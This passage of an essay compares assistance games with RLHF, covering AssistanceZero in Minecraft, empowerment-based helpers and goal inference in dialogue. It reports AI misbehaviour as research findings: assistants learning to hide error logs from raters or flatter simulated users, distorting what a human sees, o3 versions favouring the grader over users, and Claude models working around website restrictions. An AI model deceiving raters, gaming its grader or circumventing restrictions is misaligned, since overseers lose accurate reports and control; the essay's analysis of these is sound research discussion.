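1. It picks an assistant action that looks valuable or that it has seldom tried.
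2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and averages the reward over the houses it considers possible.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, estimates the value of that situation, and uses the result to update its estimates for the earlier moves.

Suppose the network gives a cell a 70% chance of being stone, 20% of being air and 10% of being wood. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and placing wood is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the chance of stone were only 45%, placing it would be worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, and the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until the human revealed more.

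In simulation, the program can compare its predictions with the true house and the human's real moves, and it trains the network on the differences. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with the same simulated human, who had limited time and rarely finished a house alone:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
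| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The network needed memory to be useful. In a separate test, a version that couldn't remember earlier moves contributed nothing. The assistant needed the search only during training, and did just as well when the researchers switched it off afterwards and let the network choose moves directly.

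### Eighteen games with five people

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated human may be no help to a real one. To find out how people build, the researchers recorded 18 games by five people. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. They then compared eight models of a human player. Four of them show the pattern:

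| Model of the human | Error in predicting people's moves | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded games | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The first model approximates noisy rationality, which much of the theory of assistance games assumes in people. It was the worst at predicting what people did, and it built far too fast. Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real players. The fourth model looks ahead for moves that earn reward while favouring those a person would be likely to make. The researchers chose it to train their final assistant.

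### How much the assistant helped

With this simulated human, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on commercial practice. The first resembled code-completion tools. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's moves, and acted only when it was confident of the next move. They made the second by training the first further to imitate the expert helper in the recorded games, much as developers train a language model on sample answers before RLHF.

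| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Completion | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human about 65 actions, and the other two saved about five.

The researchers then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built walls one block too high and the human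 broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can use uncertainty about a goal to help real people, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But the designers supplied two things that a general assistant would lack: a roughly correct prior, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and an agreed aim, which was to match the blueprint. The comparison with imitation was also uneven, because the imitation assistant had only nine games with an expert to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers liked.

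The researchers made no comparison with full RLHF. In RLHF, raters normally judge one response at a time, and more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements. The researchers couldn't see how a rater would decide whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. They point out that language models trained only on sample answers can come close to those trained with RLHF, but that doesn't show how well RLHF would have worked in Minecraft.

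### Where RLHF differs

The two methods differ at each stage of building an assistant:

| | RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Compares the assistant's outputs | Acts alongside the assistant |
| What training maximises | A score that predicts raters' choices | The human's reward, which depends on the hidden θ |
| Over what period | Usually a single reply | The whole interaction |
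| What happens to uncertainty about the goal | Training reduces it to one reward model | The assistant keeps a belief about θ and updates it |
| What designers must supply | Comparisons by raters | A prior over goals and a model of how people act |

Suppose a user asks for a report on Georgia and is equally likely to mean the country or the American state. The right report is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Raters who judge a single reply might give a clarifying question 1 point, since it contains no report. Guessing earns an average of 5, so RLHF teaches the model to guess. In an assistance game, the value of asking depends on the whole conversation. If the nuisance of answering the question subtracts 1 point, asking earns 9 because it leads to the right report, so the best assistant asks.

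*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell also co-authored, describes RLHF as a special case of the assistance problem in which a person can only state a preference. The person's part therefore ends before the assistant starts work. The assistant then pursues a fixed objective, as in the standard model, except that the objective comes from raters instead of a programmer.

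Training over more turns narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *UserRL* (2025) trained small language models in long conversations with simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) did the same and rewarded the assistant for its average rating across a conversation. This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions early on, but it is still trained to get a good rating, which it could also do by flattering the simulated user. The paper sensibly tested the assistants against a separate checklist for each task.

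### Raters who see only part of what happened

A bad result can most easily get a good rating when the rater can't see everything. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log of its work. The assistant can add a command that stops error messages from reaching the log.

Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 10, a failed one −4 and no attempt 0, and hiding errors lowers the value of any result by 1. A success message looks the same whether or not errors are hidden, so the rater values it at 10. If the log is empty, she assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt.

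| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −5p |
| Installs, with errors visible | 3 | 3 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | 2 | 5 − 2.5p |

If p is 20%, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 80% sure that a failure was hidden when the log is empty.

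Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Some programs print nothing when they install correctly. If the rater takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, RLHF can teach it to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the earlier problem deceptive inflation. They proved that if the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't actually the best, that behaviour must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

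The obvious remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater could see and what she would have believed. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given this information found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because in that test, as in the failed one, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to identify her preferences. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors, no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater minds the hiding.

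### Do assistance games remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that they do, because the assistant's score depends on the human's true reward, not her feedback. In the installation example, an assistant that maximised the true values would leave the errors visible and get 3 instead of 2.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) gives a similar example. The assistant installs software, which works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Logging is initially off. Without a log, she should never run the experiment, because it is worth −0.5 on average. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which lets her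 see when its installation has failed.

But the same paper, which Russell also co-authored, found three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's goals might restrict or distort what she sees:

- **The assistant knows something she doesn't.** The human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which will work on her machine. If six versions are available and two of them work, she succeeds a third of the time by picking at random. If the assistant removes the other four from the list, she always succeeds.
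- **It wants to learn her preferences.** She is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors on her behalf. By making one of the ordinary computers look like a graphics machine, it can find out which kind she prefers.
- **She makes mistakes.** One of two settings is worth nothing. The other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary tells her only which setting is better. A noisily rational human with a β of 1 gets about 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, because she often chooses wrongly when she knows that only 1 is at stake.

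Better communication removes the first two reasons. If the assistant can tell her which versions work, it doesn't need to hide the rest. If she can tell it what kind of computer she likes, it doesn't need to disguise one. Emmons and colleagues proved that when both can communicate everything they know without effort or misunderstanding, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no interference. They expect real communication to fall short of this.

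They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant removes unsuitable versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. This reasoning fits the list but not the disguised computer, at least for ordinary users, who don't know their assistant's strategy and would feel it had lied to them.

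The claim by Laidlaw and colleagues is therefore too broad. An assistance game removes the incentive to make bad work look good, which is the main danger in RLHF, but an assistant may still mislead someone for her own benefit. Even the narrower claim holds only if training scores the assistant by the human's true reward. That was easy in Minecraft, where the program could compare the building with the blueprint.

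### Assistance games played in words

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could replace RLHF for language models. The players' actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of which the human can't see. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs the human would never notice.

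The plan is stronger with hidden tests than with a language model as judge. The model is another rater with a limited view, so an assistant could learn to fool it. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the incentive to do so would be weaker, because the judge would have the task description and be as capable as the assistant.

People also add requirements as they talk, which a fixed task description leaves out. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. They replace θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow or shrink during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies.

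Nobody can list every goal a user might have in advance, so Ma and colleagues' program has a language model propose sets of goals that fit the conversation and discard the unlikely ones. The model then compares the remaining sets in pairs, and the program keeps score. A set with 6 points for wins and 2 for losses has an estimated 75% chance of winning a comparison, and so does a set with 60 and 20, but the second estimate is much more certain. The program acts only on sets that score high enough with enough certainty, and it can talk to the user about the others. In simulated shopping, housework and programming, it matched users' intentions better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. The researchers don't claim that its inferences are optimal.

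The value-of-information program by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is also an assistance game. A language model lists what the user might mean, scores how well each possibility fits the conversation, and predicts how a user with that intention would answer a question. To make the test more realistic, the researchers gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulated user it was talking to.

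Both programs keep their uncertainty in a form people can read. A shopper could see from the list that the assistant has missed her allergy. But neither program can consider a goal that its language model never suggests, which is the problem of a prior that excludes the truth.

### Helping without working out what people want

Some researchers avoid that problem by not inferring goals at all. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the human's empowerment, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. In simplified form:

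empowerment = average of log (probability of a future state given her action / probability of that state without knowing her action)

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors. If the doors lead to different rooms, her choice determines where she ends up, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If a box blocks one door and she ends up in the same room whichever she chooses, her empowerment is 0. An assistant that maximises her empowerment moves the box, even if it doesn't know which room she wants.

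Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough period, high empowerment guarantees a noisily rational human a certain average reward. The proof assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals aren't spread like this, since most people care a great deal about a few outcomes and not at all about most others.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human. Their assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens. An assistant that tried to infer the human's reward function scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The assistant that tried to infer the reward did much worse than the random one in the third kitchen, which shows how badly an assistant can do when it infers the wrong reward.

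Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, so an assistant that counted only options would discourage people from having children. Myers and colleagues say that an assistant shouldn't do so for that reason.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They reason that someone typing predictable code has little influence on what happens next, so the assistant should write the predictable part and leave the decisions to the programmer. Their method cuts off an existing program at a random point and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above a set threshold. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.92 after three pieces to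 0.46 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop.

In tests with a simulated programmer, this raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192% over assistants trained to write continuations of a fixed length. The researchers then asked 18 people to try the assistant and an untrained one that stopped after 20 pieces of code. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, but it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333. That is about 17 accepted suggestions per person from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so the trained assistant's advantage was that it interrupted people less and left them less to delete.

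The completion assistant in Minecraft also acted only when it could predict the human's next move, and it saved her about five actions out of 245. Finishing what someone was about to do anyway is safe and pleasant, but an assistant that works out her goal can help her much more.

In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026), the helper pursues the human's objective without representing it. It sees only her actions and adjusts its own in response. The paper proves that the pair converges on the best joint behaviour over repeated interactions, and reports the same result in experiments with people and with a program balancing a pole on a moving cart.

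The proof requires a smooth objective for which, whenever small changes make no difference, the pair has already found the best result. Someone who likes a room at 21 degrees and minds more the further it is from that meets this condition. The condition fails for someone who is happy at 18 or 24 but dislikes everything in between, because small changes around 21 would make no difference to her even though 21 is the worst of the three. Many human preferences have several good options with worse compromises between them, so the theorem suits tasks such as steering and balancing better than planning a holiday.

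### Can training install an objective?

Assistance games require that designers can set a machine's objective. They can do this in a route planner, where the objective is an explicit part of the program. A language model has no explicit objective in its program, so developers reward its outputs and adjust the network to increase the reward. The resulting model may pursue anything that correlated with reward during training. If so, developers can't satisfy Russell's first principle with present methods, and replacing a fixed objective with an uncertain one doesn't solve this problem.

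The objection applies to AssistanceZero too. The search calculated rewards explicitly during training, but the network did just as well without it, using only behavior learned from the search. That behavior helped people in houses like the ones the network had trained on, but this does not guarantee that the network has the objective of helping people.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives the objection experimental support. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favoured.

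This is a serious problem for the plan to train language models in assistance games, because those games also need a grader. Designers may intend the grader's score to stand for the user's true reward, but the model could learn to pursue the score itself. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that serves its grader, not that it always will. The run included no safety training, and it wasn't an assistance game, in which the model would have practised working out what a user wants. The same method could test an assistant trained in an assistance game, by teaching it that the grader and the user disagree and seeing which it serves.

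Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes behaviour outside such experiments. The company found that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

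A machine built on Russell's principles would treat a restriction as evidence that somebody didn't want it to go further, and would stop or ask. Claude often did neither, so a leading company's training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour the principle calls for. But the report wasn't a test of assistance games and doesn't count against them. The actions alone also don't show what went wrong inside the models. A model that aimed only to finish its task might get round a restriction, and so might one that aimed to help but misjudged the restriction's purpose.

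One response is to keep the objective outside the network, as both Ma and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do. Their programs store beliefs about what the user wants in ordinary code or written lists, so designers can inspect these beliefs and change how the assistant uses them. This partly answers the objection. But a language model still proposes the goals and estimates how likely they are, and in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program it also estimates how well each action would serve those goals. If training has given that model aims of its own, they could influence every number in the calculation.
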